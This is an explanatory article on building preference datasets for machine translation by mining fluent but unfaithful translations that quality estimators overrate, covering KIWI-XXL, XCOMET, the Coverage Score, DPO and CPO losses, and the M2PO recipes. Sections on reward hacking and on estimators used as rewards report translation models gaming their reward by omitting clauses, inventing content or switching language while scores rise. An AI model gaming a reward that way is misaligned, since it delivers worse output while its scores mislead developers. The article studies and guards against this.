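# Mining hard negatives from a quality estimator's blind spots to build preference datasets

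## What are quality estimators, preference pairs and hard negatives?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same input, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the chosen ones. People can supply the labels, but developers who need many thousands of them often use a quality estimator, a separate model that scores an answer without a reference answer. Quality estimators have blind spots, which are classes of answers that they systematically rank above better ones. Mining hard negatives means searching for answers in a blind spot and adding them to the dataset as rejected answers.

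The best-documented case is machine translation, particularly *M2PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a method for training translation models on preference pairs. Suppose a hospital website contains the German sentence *Die Klinik bleibt am Montag geschlossen, mit Ausnahme der Notaufnahme*, and translation systems produce five English versions of it.

| | Translation | Reads well? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
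| A | The clinic will be closed on Monday, except for the emergency department. | Yes | None |
| B | The clinic will be closed on Monday. | Yes | Leaves out the exception |
| C | The clinic will be closed on Monday because of building work, except for the emergency department. | Yes | Invents a reason |
| D | On Monday stays the clinic closed, excepted the emergency department. | No | Clumsy, but complete |
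| E | Many thanks for your kind letter. | Yes | Has nothing to do with the source |

### Fluency and faithfulness

Fluency is how natural a text sounds in its own language, so a reader can judge it without knowing German. Faithfulness is how closely a translation matches the meaning of its source, with nothing added or left out. D is faithful but not fluent. B has the opposite problem, which is more dangerous because a patient who reads it may conclude that the emergency department is shut.

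*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of translations in 18 language directions annotated by professional translators, distinguishes two kinds of unfaithful translation. A hallucination contains information unrelated to the input, and an omission lacks some of the information in the source. The annotation guidelines also separate hallucination from mistranslation. Translating *Notaufnahme* as "reception desk" would be a mistranslation, because an annotator could still see how the German word led to the English one (*Aufnahme* can mean admission). "Because of building work" is a hallucination, because nothing in the source leads to it.

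Dale and colleagues grade severity by the number of words affected. A word-level error affects one or two words, a partial error affects three or more, and a full error affects all of them except perhaps one or two. B drops four of the ten German words, so it is a partial omission. C is a partial hallucination, and E is both a full hallucination and a full omission. Word count is a crude measure of harm, because dropping the single word *nicht* ("not") can reverse a sentence's meaning. Wang and colleagues group partial hallucinations and partial omissions as "partial errors". These matter most for mining because the rest of the translation is correct and reads well. Dale and colleagues point out that readers can recognize garbled text without seeing the source, but hallucinations and omissions are mostly fluent, so finding them requires comparing the translation with the source.

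### Why a model does the labelling

Human labels are slow to collect. In *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) had one linguist per language pair rate five translations of each of 200 sentences, and the 1,000 ratings took 10 to 11 hours. The dataset they then built has 18,000 source sentences, most with five or six translations, and would have taken roughly a thousand hours to rate at that pace. Automatic labels cost very little. Wang and colleagues report spending about nine dollars to have GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, grade the faithfulness of some 160,000 translations.

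Under the usual labelling rule, several systems translate the same sentence and the estimator scores every translation. The highest-scoring translation becomes the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected answer. *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same chosen answer but draws the rejected one at random from all the candidates that score clearly below it.

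Either way, the accuracy of the labels depends on the accuracy of the scores. When Agrawal and colleagues compared estimators with their linguists, the best estimator (an average of two models) picked a translation that the linguist had also ranked top in 47% of cases for English to German and 49% for Chinese to English. The translations were hard to rank because they were mostly good and close in quality, but preference datasets increasingly consist of translations like these. Besides adding noise, a wrong ranking can teach a model to make errors. If an estimator scores B above A, the rule can make B the chosen answer and A the rejected one, and the dataset then teaches the model to omit content.

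### KIWI-XXL, XCOMET and the Coverage Score

*M2PO* gets the quality scores for its training data from an estimator called KIWI-XXL. Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) built it for a public competition in quality estimation and describe it in *Scaling up COMETKIWI*. It takes the source sentence and the translation and returns one number. The largest version has 10.7 billion parameters, and its training data held more than 940,000 translations with human quality scores, in 38 language pairs. Many of those scores are direct assessments, in which an annotator gives a translation a single mark from 0 to 100. That mark reflects both adequacy (roughly, faithfulness) and fluency (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023, *xCOMET*). An estimator that learns to predict such marks also combines the two, so its score for D or B cannot show whether grammar or missing content lowered it.

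XCOMET is more flexible about its input. It can compare a translation with the source, with a human reference translation or with both, and when no reference exists it works as a quality estimator. Besides a score between 0 and 1, it marks stretches of the translation as minor, major or critical errors. Part of the score, when a reference is present, comes from counting these marks:

$$\frac{25 - (n_{\text{minor}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}} + 10\,n_{\text{critical}})}{25}$$

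where each $n$ is the number of errors of that severity, and the result never falls below zero. If XCOMET marked "because of building work" in C as one major error, this part would come to 0.8. B is a harder case for the method, because it contains no wrong word to mark. Wang and colleagues use XCOMET to test finished translation models, and Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, average it with KIWI-XXL to label training pairs.

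The Coverage Score measures only faithfulness. In *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*, Wu, Nagata and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a source and its translation, asked whether the translation contained hallucinations or omissions, and told it to answer only with a coverage percentage. On translations from *HalOmi*, the score averaged 88 for those without omissions, 66 for those with partial omissions and 2 for those with full omissions. Its correlation with human labels was 0.57 for omissions and 0.60 for hallucinations. The score therefore separates the groups well on average but is much less reliable for a single sentence. The prompt also leaves unclear how to score a translation like C, which covers the whole source and then adds to it. Wang and colleagues compute the score with Gemini-2.0-Flash and use it as their main test of faithfulness.

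Wu and colleagues use "coverage score" for a different measure. They run a word aligner, a program that links each source word to its counterpart in the translation, and calculate the percentage of source words with at least one link, which would be about 60 for B. They use this score to select training pairs without any language-model judge.

Using different scores for training and testing helps guard against reward hacking, where a model raises its reward score without improving what the score is meant to measure. For example, a translation model could learn to drop awkward clauses if KIWI-XXL rated the shorter sentences higher. XCOMET offers only partial protection because it shares its type of encoder and much of its human rating data with KIWI-XXL. The Coverage Score is a more independent check.

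### How a preference pair becomes a training signal

A preference model is any model that has learned from preference pairs. The classic form is a separate reward model, which gives each answer a number, and its training rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

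Here $x$ is the input (the German sentence), $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one ($w$ and $l$ stand for winner and loser), $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two rewards into a probability. The left-hand side is the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs in the dataset:

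$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose A is the chosen answer and B is the rejected one. A reward model that gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 2 assigns a probability of 0.27 to the correct order, which gives a loss of 1.31. If training swaps the two rewards, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

A reward model does not translate anything. In the older recipe a second stage uses reinforcement learning to train the policy, which is the model that writes the answers, to earn high rewards without straying too far from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of itself from before this training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), removes the separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation.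 For any reward function, the best possible policy $\pi^*$ has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The expression $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that a model gives to answer $y$ for input $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the policy must stay near the reference, and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

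$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers in a pair, so it disappears when one subtracts one reward from the other. What remains, with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ (where $\theta$ stands for its parameters) in place of $\pi^*$, is a reward that depends only on the two models:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

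Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, once for each answer, yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is why a policy trained by DPO is also a preference model. $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is a reward, and anyone with both models can compute it for any two translations to see which ranks higher under the policy. If training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the reward gap is 0.14, and the policy's implied probability that A is better is 53%.

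DPO needs two models in memory and has to run both. Xu and colleagues therefore replace the reference model with a uniform one that gives every answer the same probability, so that it cancels out, and they add a second term that rewards the policy for producing the chosen translation. The result is contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), the loss on which *M2PO* builds:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x)$$

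Here $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ replaces the DPO reward, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added term (Xu and colleagues in effect use 1). Agrawal and colleagues explain that without this term, the loss could fall while the chosen translation became less probable, as long as the rejected one lost probability faster. The risk is greatest when the two translations differ by only a few words, as A and B do.

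Because CPO drops the reference model, a translation that omits words starts with an advantage. Each additional word can only lower a sequence's probability, so training on a CPO pair that rejects B has to overcome B's initial advantage over the longer A.

### Where hard negatives come from

The term "hard negative" came to preference learning from the training of search systems. A search model learns from a query, a passage that answers it (the positive) and passages that do not (the negatives). Random passages make poor negatives because even a half-trained model can tell them apart from the positive. *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (2020) explains that such easy negatives have gradients close to zero. Gradients determine how far each example moves the model's parameters, so easy negatives contribute almost nothing to training.

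The same holds for the losses above. The force with which a pair pushes two rewards apart is $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$. If a reward model already places A six points above E, the thank-you note, the force is about 0.0025. If it rates A and B equally, the force is 0.5, about 200 times as large. The model would soon learn almost nothing from a dataset full of pairs like A and E, but it can still learn from B, a negative that deserves rejection but is hard to tell from a good answer.

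Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, carry the idea over to language models by treating the prompt as the query and the possible answers as the passages. They order negatives by difficulty:

1. a random answer with no relation to the prompt;
2. an answer to a related but different prompt;
3. a wrong answer to the right prompt, sampled at high temperature (a setting that makes the model's word choices more random);
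4. a wrong answer to the right prompt, sampled at low temperature.

In a test on school mathematics problems, each increase in the difficulty of the negatives produced a better model. On general chat prompts, lowering the temperature improved performance up to a point, after which the answers became too similar and performance dropped.

The mathematics result used problems with known solutions, so a wrong answer was reliably wrong. Translation lacks this advantage. In search, *SimANS* (2022) reports that taking the highest-ranked negatives tends to pick up false negatives, which are good answers wrongly labelled as ones to reject. They resemble the positive because they are also relevant. A mined negative, which is a hard negative selected for a high quality score and a low faithfulness score, could be a false negative too. B would be selected if the estimator scores it highly. But "On Monday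 only the emergency department will be open", a good translation of the notice, could also be selected if the faithfulness check wrongly flags its free wording as an omission.

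## What does a quality estimator miss?

Mining high-scoring unfaithful translations makes sense only if the estimator ranks them above better ones. The main evidence that KIWI-XXL does so is an analysis of the *HalOmi* dataset by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Single-Reward*, the preprint of *M2PO*. The full dataset has 2,865 translations, according to *OTTAWA* (2024), a paper on detecting the same kinds of error. Wang, Xu and colleagues scored 1,759 of them and compared the scores with the human labels. The average scores were as follows.

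| | Hallucination: none | partial | full | Omission: none | partial | full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of translations | 1,120 | 360 | 279 | 760 | 742 | 257 |
| KIWI-XXL | 63.7 | 24.3 | 9.8 | 64.3 | 36.1 | 9.4 |
| XCOMET | 76.8 | 36.4 | 16.4 | 79.5 | 52.9 | 16.1 |
| Coverage Score | 85.0 | 48.5 | 9.3 | 81.0 | 60.5 | 8.7 |

These averages show no blind spot in KIWI-XXL, which penalizes partial hallucinations and partial omissions more heavily than the Coverage Score does. KIWI-XXL's average score is 62% lower for translations with a partial hallucination than for those without one, while the average Coverage Score is 43% lower. For partial omissions, KIWI-XXL's average drops by 44% and the Coverage Score's by 25%. Any blind spot must lie in how widely KIWI-XXL's scores vary around the average, or in how it ranks competing translations of the same sentence.

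### The correlation argument

Wang and colleagues concluded that partial errors seriously impair KIWI-XXL and XCOMET but not the Coverage Score. They measured each score's correlation with the human labels, then removed every translation with a partial error and measured again. For omissions, KIWI-XXL's correlation rose from 0.547 to 0.666, and XCOMET's rose from 0.611 to 0.767. For hallucinations, the Coverage Score's correlation rose only from 0.767 to 0.771.

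Removing the middle of a scale tends to raise any correlation. Someone who guesses ages from photographs will achieve a higher correlation on a set of children and pensioners than on a set that also includes people in their forties, even though they are no better at guessing. The Coverage Score shows the same effect on omissions, where its correlation rose by 0.0795.

The counts in the table allow a rough estimate of how large this effect should be. Number the severity levels 0, 1 and 2, and suppose that a score falls by the same amount at each step and varies equally at every level. If its correlation with the labels is $r$ over all translations, its correlation without the middle level is

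$$r' = \sqrt{\frac{V' r^2}{V' r^2 + V(1-r^2)}}$$

where $V$ and $V'$ are the variances of the labels before and after the removal. For omissions they are 0.50 and 0.76. The next table applies the formula to the correlations in the ACL 2026 version of *M2PO*, multiplied by 100. Wang and colleagues added a word aligner, WSPAlign, to that version.

| Omissions | All translations | Without partial errors | Rise | Rise expected from the formula |
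|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIWI-XXL | 54.3 | 65.9 | 11.6 | 8.1 |
| XCOMET | 62.4 | 73.1 | 10.7 | 7.8 |
| WSPAlign | 63.7 | 72.6 | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| Coverage Score | 71.7 | 79.7 | 8.0 | 6.8 |

So the correlation of a score with no special weakness for partial errors would still have risen by about 8 points, compared with 11.6 for KIWI-XXL. WSPAlign is a useful control because it links words and does not judge fluency, and its correlation also rises by almost 9 points. The excess over the expected rise is about 3 points for the two estimators and about 1 point for the other two scores. KIWI-XXL's average for partial omissions is almost exactly halfway between its averages for none and full, so its excess most likely comes from wider variation in its scores within the partial group.

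Some of that variation may be legitimate. The severity levels are based only on word counts, so a partial omission can be three words out of forty or nearly the whole sentence, and a good estimator should score these very differently. In one example from Dale and colleagues, the English source says that most televisions are made "in a way" to please the general public, and the Spanish translation leaves out those three words. A high score would be reasonable there.

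The ACL version also plots both estimators' scores against the Coverage Score. They agree at the two ends of the range, but between coverage values of about 30 and 80 the estimators' scores fluctuate instead of rising steadily. Wang and colleagues call this range the "Zone of Uncertainty". A language model assigns the Coverage Score, so errors in that score could cause some of the fluctuation. Those errors are unlikely to cause all of it, because the average log probability that a translation model assigns to each translation rises steadily over the same range.

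Dale and colleagues measured this more directly by counting how often a score correctly ranked pairs of translations with different severity labels. COMET-QE, an older estimator from the same family as KIWI-XXL, ranked 75% of pairs correctly for hallucinations but only 59% for omissions, where guessing would give 50%. The best method for omissions, which traces how much each source word contributed to the translation, reached 77%. This suggests that omissions are harder for estimators than hallucinations, although KIWI-XXL may perform differently because it is newer and much larger.

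### Weaknesses in the data

The translations in *HalOmi* all come from one fairly small model with 600 million parameters. Dale and colleagues chose only about a quarter of them at random and picked about a third because automatic detectors, including COMET-QE, had rated them worst. They drew the rest at random too, but with better odds for translations that the detectors rated badly. This was a sensible way to find rare errors, but it probably leaves out many of the errors that matter most for mining, those that an estimator rates highly. It also brings in correct translations with undeservedly low scores.

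*HalOmi* also has no Japanese, one of the three languages that the ACL version pairs with English. Only 1,537 of *HalOmi*'s translations are between English and a well-resourced language, so at least 222 of the 1,759 involve Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba, for which estimators have seen little data. Dale and colleagues use four severity levels and the analysis uses three, so Wang and colleagues must have either dropped the word-level errors or merged them into another group.

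Some of the printed figures are inconsistent. The preprint gives KIWI-XXL's rise on omissions as 11.49 points, but its correlations differ by 11.94. The ACL version repeats the average scores but has different correlations for both estimators, which reduces XCOMET's rise on omissions from 15.5 points to 10.7. If the hallucination and omission columns describe the same 1,759 translations, the overall average score should be the same in both. For XCOMET it is (59.0), but for KIWI-XXL it is 47.1 in one and 44.4 in the other. These errors do not overturn the general pattern, but they matter for an excess as small as 3 points.

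### Wrong rankings between translations of one sentence

Labelling depends on how an estimator ranks translations of the same sentence. *HalOmi* has only one translation per source sentence in each direction, so it cannot show this. The evidence on ranking consists of individual examples. In the clearest one from Wang and colleagues, three models translate "At the time, nearly 100 residents were evacuated from the area" into Chinese.

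| Model | Translation | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET | Coverage Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GemmaX2-28-9B (the base model) | Leaves the word "evacuated" in English | 80.08 | 99.00 | 85 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Faithful | 73.88 | 99.20 | 100 |
| GemmaX2-28-9B after *M2PO* training | Faithful | 96.29 | 99.98 | 100 |

If a dataset contained only the first two translations, KIWI-XXL would make the flawed one the chosen answer by 6 points. XCOMET ranks them correctly, but by only 0.2 points.

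The third translation helps to explain the mistake. It is nearly identical to the first but finishes the sentence in Chinese, and KIWI-XXL scores it 16 points higher. So KIWI-XXL takes points off for the English word, but it takes off more, 22 points, for the differences in wording between the two faithful translations. It gives the error too little weight compared with ordinary variation in phrasing.

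KIWI-XXL may miss the untranslated "evacuated" because its encoder, which represents many languages in a shared space, places the word close to its Chinese equivalent, so the meaning appears to be present. Fluency is a poor explanation, since a Chinese sentence that ends in an English verb does not read well. The error is also not a hallucination under the *HalOmi* guidelines, because the word comes straight from the source.

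A German notice about recycling only completely emptied containers (*nur restentleerte Gebinde*) fits the fluency explanation better. The base model translated it as "Please submit emptied containers for recycling", which omits both "only" and "completely". GPT-4o-mini kept "only" but used the odd phrase "contribute emptied containers to recycling". KIWI-XXL gave the first version 69.38 and the second 45.48. MetricX-24-XXL, a separate metric developed at Google, also ranked the first version higher, so the mistake is not unique to KIWI-XXL, but XCOMET ranked the second higher.

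The third published example is less convincing. The source mentions *kǒushuǐ jī*, a Sichuan dish of cold poached chicken in chilli sauce, and KIWI-XXL scores "cold chicken" above the literal "mouth-watering chicken". It is hard to say which translation is less useful to an English reader.

These examples show that estimators make ranking errors, including large ones. But Wang and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often an estimator ranks an unfaithful translation first.

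### Why fluency can outweigh faithfulness

Quality estimators miss some errors partly because many of the ratings they learn from combine fluency and faithfulness into a single score. Dale and colleagues note that even more detailed rating schemes do not separate hallucinations and omissions from other translation errors.

Subtle errors are also rare. On WMT23, a public test set, Wang and colleagues found that 7.6% of the base model's translations had a Coverage Score between 30 and 80, and only 0.1% scored lower. Training reduces an estimator's average error over all its training examples. If more than nine in ten translations are broadly faithful, their ratings differ mostly because of grammar, word choice and style, and a model can predict those ratings quite well without checking every clause against the source. Training therefore does little to stop the estimator from favouring fluency,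 even though nobody designed it to do so.

Faithfulness is also harder to assess than fluency, because the estimator has to compare the translation with its source. An omission leaves no trace in the translation, which would explain why COMET-QE did much worse on omissions than on hallucinations. The comparison is even harder in languages for which the estimator has seen little text. When Dale and colleagues tested for both kinds of error together, COMET-QE ordered 71% of pairs correctly in well-resourced directions and 63% in low-resource ones.

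### What happened when estimators became rewards

A rare error can become common if training selects for it. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) saw this in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* when they used quality estimators as reward models. Their translation model produced eight candidates for each source sentence, the estimator scored them, and the model trained on the highest-scoring one. The process then repeated with the updated model.

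Suppose that one translation in a hundred has a flaw that the estimator always overrates. The chance that at least one of eight candidates has the flaw is $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 8%, so about 8% of the winners will have it. If the model learned to reproduce the flaw at that rate, about 47% of the next round's winners would have it. Real training moves more slowly, but He and colleagues also found that errors that were rare in the early and middle stages surged later, while the reward kept rising.

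In the paper's main example, the estimator COMET-QE-DA gave a score of 2.84 to a correct English translation of a Chinese heading about drinking Red Label whisky. It gave 5.60 to a version that added five invented rules for responsible drinking, and 4.58 to a translation into German instead of English.

In six of the eight combinations of model, languages and estimator in the main results, training on the estimator's choices improved the final score on BLEURT, a metric that compares a translation with a human reference. The worst failure came when the multilingual model NLLB-200-1.3B was trained on translation between English, Ukrainian and Czech with COMET-QE-DA as the reward. Its average BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4, and many of its translations were in the wrong language. Yet its score on COMET, another reference-based metric, rose from 71.2 to 73.6. He and colleagues suspect that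 COMET shares COMET-QE-DA's weakness because the two are so similar.

They addressed this with a rule that disqualifies any candidate whose length is out of proportion to the source or whose language is wrong. With the rule in place, the failed model reached a BLEURT score of 65.9. Professional translators also compared a Llama-2 model trained this way with the same model before the training, and judged the trained model's translations better or equally good in 92.5% of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English. The rule does not address subtler errors, as He and colleagues admit. It would not catch the missing emergency department in the hospital notice, because that translation is in the right language and about the right length.

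Training on a learned metric does not always damage faithfulness. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) used BLEURT as the reward and asked crowd workers to compare the results. The BLEURT-trained model won on every dataset for only one criterion, coverage, which measures whether any meaning is missing. The test was small, with 50 comparisons per pair of models on each dataset. BLEURT also has an advantage over a quality estimator because it can compare the translation with a same-language reference that contains the missing content.

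### Metrics under optimisation since 2025

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) found that when developers use the same or related metrics to build and evaluate a system, the scores correlate less closely with human judgement. Scores for individual translations were strongly distorted even on metrics that nobody had optimised directly. This casts doubt on the common practice of training with one metric and testing with a related one, as *M2PO* does with KIWI-XXL and XCOMET.

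Researchers have become more careful as a result. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses one estimator only to select translations, then evaluates them with five reference-based metrics and, for English to Japanese, with human raters. The organisers of the 2025 WMT translation competition warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic scores might favour systems that use quality estimation to choose their output. The official evaluation relied on professional annotators, as Kocmi (2025) reports in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

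Replacing estimators with large language models has not solved the problem either. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models were good at ranking whole translation systems, but older metrics with access to a reference did better on individual segments, and accurate error detection remained difficult. Some researchers are trying to improve the estimators themselves. ReMedy, for example, learns from pairwise preferences because absolute ratings are noisy (*RIVAL*, 2025).

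Others leave the estimator unchanged and add further checks. *Mending the Holes* (2026) bases a translation model's reward on scores from a quality estimator, a check that the output is in the right language, and a word aligner. The rule of He and colleagues also catches output in the wrong language, but it misses omissions, which the word aligner can catch.

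## How are the negatives found and turned into pairs?

Mining uses two scores for every answer. One is the quality estimator's score, written $q$ below. The other, $f$, comes from a faithfulness check, a second model that looks for unfaithful answers. The general procedure has four steps:

1. Sample $K$ answers to each input.
2. Compute $q$ and $f$ for every answer.
3. Keep each answer with $q \ge \tau_q$ and $f \le \tau_f$ as a mined negative. The thresholds $\tau_q$ and $\tau_f$ fix what counts as a high quality score and a low faithfulness score.
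4. Pair each mined negative, as the rejected answer, with a better answer to the same input.

Suppose the five translations of the hospital notice receive these scores out of 100:

| | Translation | $q$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Complete and fluent | 84 | 96 |
| B | Leaves out the emergency department | 88 | 60 |
| C | Invents building work | 80 | 65 |
| D | Complete but clumsy | 48 | 94 |
| E | Thank-you note | 6 | 2 |

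With $\tau_q = 75$ and $\tau_f = 70$, the procedure yields two pairs, A over B and A over C. The usual labelling rule uses only $q$, so it would choose B and reject E.

A rule that used only $f$ would choose A and reject E. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies such a rule to chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, by choosing the most faithful of several samples and rejecting the least faithful. For the hospital notice, the rule would label the pair correctly but give an easy negative. Mining also needs the quality score to find negatives that look good.

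Mining can only find errors that sampling produces. On WMT23, 7.7% of the translations by GemmaX2-28-9B, the main base model in the ACL version of *M2PO*, had a Coverage Score of 80 or less. If each sample independently had a 7.7% chance of scoring that low, a set of four would include at least one such translation 27% of the time, and a set of sixteen 72% of the time. The real figures are probably lower, because a difficult sentence tends to cause errors in several samples at once. A higher temperature produces more errors, but many of the extra ones will be obvious mistakes that the estimator already scores low.

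The choice of faithfulness check also affects which negatives are found. Every German word has a counterpart in C, so the alignment score of Wu and colleagues would give C a high $f$, and mining would miss it. To catch invented content, an aligner must also count the words in the translation that have no counterpart in the source.

### Where to set the thresholds

*Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2025) compares four ways to set a cut-off in search, using a fixed score, a margin below the positive passage's score, a percentage of that score, or a rule that skips the highest-ranked passages. It tunes each one, trying fixed scores in steps of 0.1 and margins and percentages in steps of 0.05. These cut-offs are upper limits that keep out false negatives, but in translation the threshold on $q$ can be a lower limit because the faithfulness check is supposed to screen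 out good answers.

A fixed minimum score works poorly for KIWI-XXL because its scores vary a lot from one sentence to the next. Of the three flawed translations that Wang and colleagues published, a minimum of 75 would keep only the translation of the evacuation sentence. It would exclude the translation of the recycling notice, which is the worst ranking error. A minimum set relative to the score of the best faithful translation of the same sentence would keep all three.

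### The October 2025 recipe

The *M2PO* preprint collects 16 candidate translations for each of 20,090 source sentences, or 321,440 in all. GPT-4o-mini is one of the main sources. The mined negatives are candidates that score high on KIWI-XXL but low on WSPAlign, the word aligner used to check faithfulness.

Wang and colleagues do not report either threshold or the number of negatives they mined. Anyone repeating the work would have to guess the thresholds. The missing count is the bigger gap, because the effect of mining depends on what share of the rejected translations were mined, and that share could be large or tiny.

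To rank the candidates, the preprint adds the two scores:

$$r_s = q + \lambda_f\, s$$

Here $s$ is the alignment score and $\lambda_f$ is a weight, which Wang and colleagues set to 1. They call $r_s$ the static score because it stays the same throughout training. They then combine it with the confidence of the model in training, which is the average log probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) of a candidate:

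$$r_d = \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y|x), \qquad r_{\text{fused}} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat r_s + \alpha\,\hat r_d$$

Dividing by the length $|y|$ removes the advantage of short translations. The hats mark scores standardised among the candidates for one source sentence, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The weight $\alpha$ rises steadily from 0.1 at the start of training to 0.9 at the end. The ACL version keeps this step and passes the result through the logistic function, which does not change the order.

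The fused score then determines the pairs. Wang and colleagues match candidates from opposite ends of the ranking, so first place goes with sixteenth, second with fifteenth, and finally eighth with ninth. Sixteen candidates give eight pairs, so the whole dataset would have 160,720 pairs if none were dropped.

This pairing differs from step 4 of the general procedure because it does not always match a rejected translation with a clearly better one. For example, it pairs the ninth-ranked candidate with the eighth. If both leave something out, the dataset still labels one of them "chosen".

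Wang and colleagues compared this pairing with two alternatives. One pairs the best candidate with every candidate in the lower half, and the other pairs every candidate in the upper half with the worst. The average XCOMET scores of the trained models differed by at most 0.32 points for translation out of English and 0.18 for translation into English, so the choice of pairing seems to matter little for general quality. Wang and colleagues did not publish Coverage Scores for this comparison, so it is harder to say whether one pairing is better for faithfulness.

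If all sixteen translations are faithful and their scores differ by only a point or two, standardising stretches these differences to the usual spread, and the bottom eight still become rejected answers.

The rising weight on confidence can also undo the effect of the faithfulness check. Suppose A's static score is one standard deviation above the mean and its confidence is average, while B's static score is one standard deviation below the mean and its confidence is one standard deviation above. The fused scores are $1-\alpha$ for A and $2\alpha - 1$ for B. A, the complete translation, ranks higher until $\alpha$ passes two thirds, about 71% of the way through training. After that, B ranks above it despite the omission.

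Confidence rose steadily with the Coverage Score on *HalOmi*, but Wang and colleagues found that confidence can be given too much weight. In the ACL version, letting $\alpha$ range from 0 to 1 gave a lower average Coverage Score than stopping at 0.9 (97.62 against 97.87). They attribute the lower score to unchecked hallucinations.

### Why adding the scores can fail

A mined negative has a high quality score by definition, so adding its quality and alignment scores can rank it above a faithful translation. For example, with equal weights, an unfaithful translation with a quality score of 90 and an alignment score of 50 totals 140, while a faithful one with scores of 62 and 74 totals 136.

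In general, write $q_u$ and $s_u$ for the scores of the unfaithful translation and $q_g$ and $s_g$ for those of the good one. Addition ranks the good translation first only if

$$\lambda_f\,(s_g - s_u) > q_u - q_g$$

In the example, the alignment scores differ by 24 points and the quality scores by 28, so $\lambda_f$ would have to exceed 28/24, or about 1.17.

The *HalOmi* averages suggest how often a weight of 1 is enough. WSPAlign's average is 69.3 for translations without omissions and 51.2 for those with partial omissions, so a typical partial omission lowers the score by about 18 points. That would correct KIWI-XXL's mistake on the evacuation sentence, where the gap is 6 points, but not on the recycling notice, where it is 24. This assumes that both scores run from 0 to 100. If the alignment score ran from 0 to 1, it could change a translation's combined score by at most one point.

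The mining step and the ranking step can therefore contradict each other. Mining selects B as a negative because it is unfaithful, but B's total may still put it in the upper half of the ranking, where the pairing rule makes it a chosen answer. A pipeline can avoid this by labeling every mined negative as rejected before ranking the other candidates.

### The ACL 2026 version

The version that appeared at ACL in July 2026 has no separate mining step. The main differences are as follows.

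| | October 2025 preprint | ACL 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Source sentences | 20,090 | About 20,000 |
| Candidates per sentence | 16 | 8 |
| Faithfulness check | WSPAlign | Four-level classifier |
| Separate mining step | Yes | No |
| Static score | Quality plus faithfulness | Quality times faithfulness |
| Pairs per sentence | 8 | 4 |

Four of the eight candidates come from GPT-4o-mini and four from GemmaX2-28-9B, all sampled at a temperature of 0.8. GPT-4o-mini then checks faithfulness by choosing one of four labels, each with a coefficient $m$.

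| Label | Definition in the prompt, in brief | $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full match | Equivalent in meaning and content | 1.0 |
| High partial match | Core meaning kept, with minor errors or omissions | 0.7 |
| Low partial match | Core meaning lost or greatly changed, but some valid fragments | 0.3 |
| No match | Unrelated or hallucinated | 0.1 |

The static score is the KIWI-XXL score multiplied by the coefficient, $r_s = q \cdot m$. Wang and colleagues replaced WSPAlign because its scores correlated less well with human labels on *HalOmi* (0.62 for hallucinations and 0.64 for omissions) than the classifier's did (0.74 and 0.71). They also built a version without commercial models, in which the base model writes all the candidates and Gemma-3-27B-it, an openly available language model, assigns the labels.

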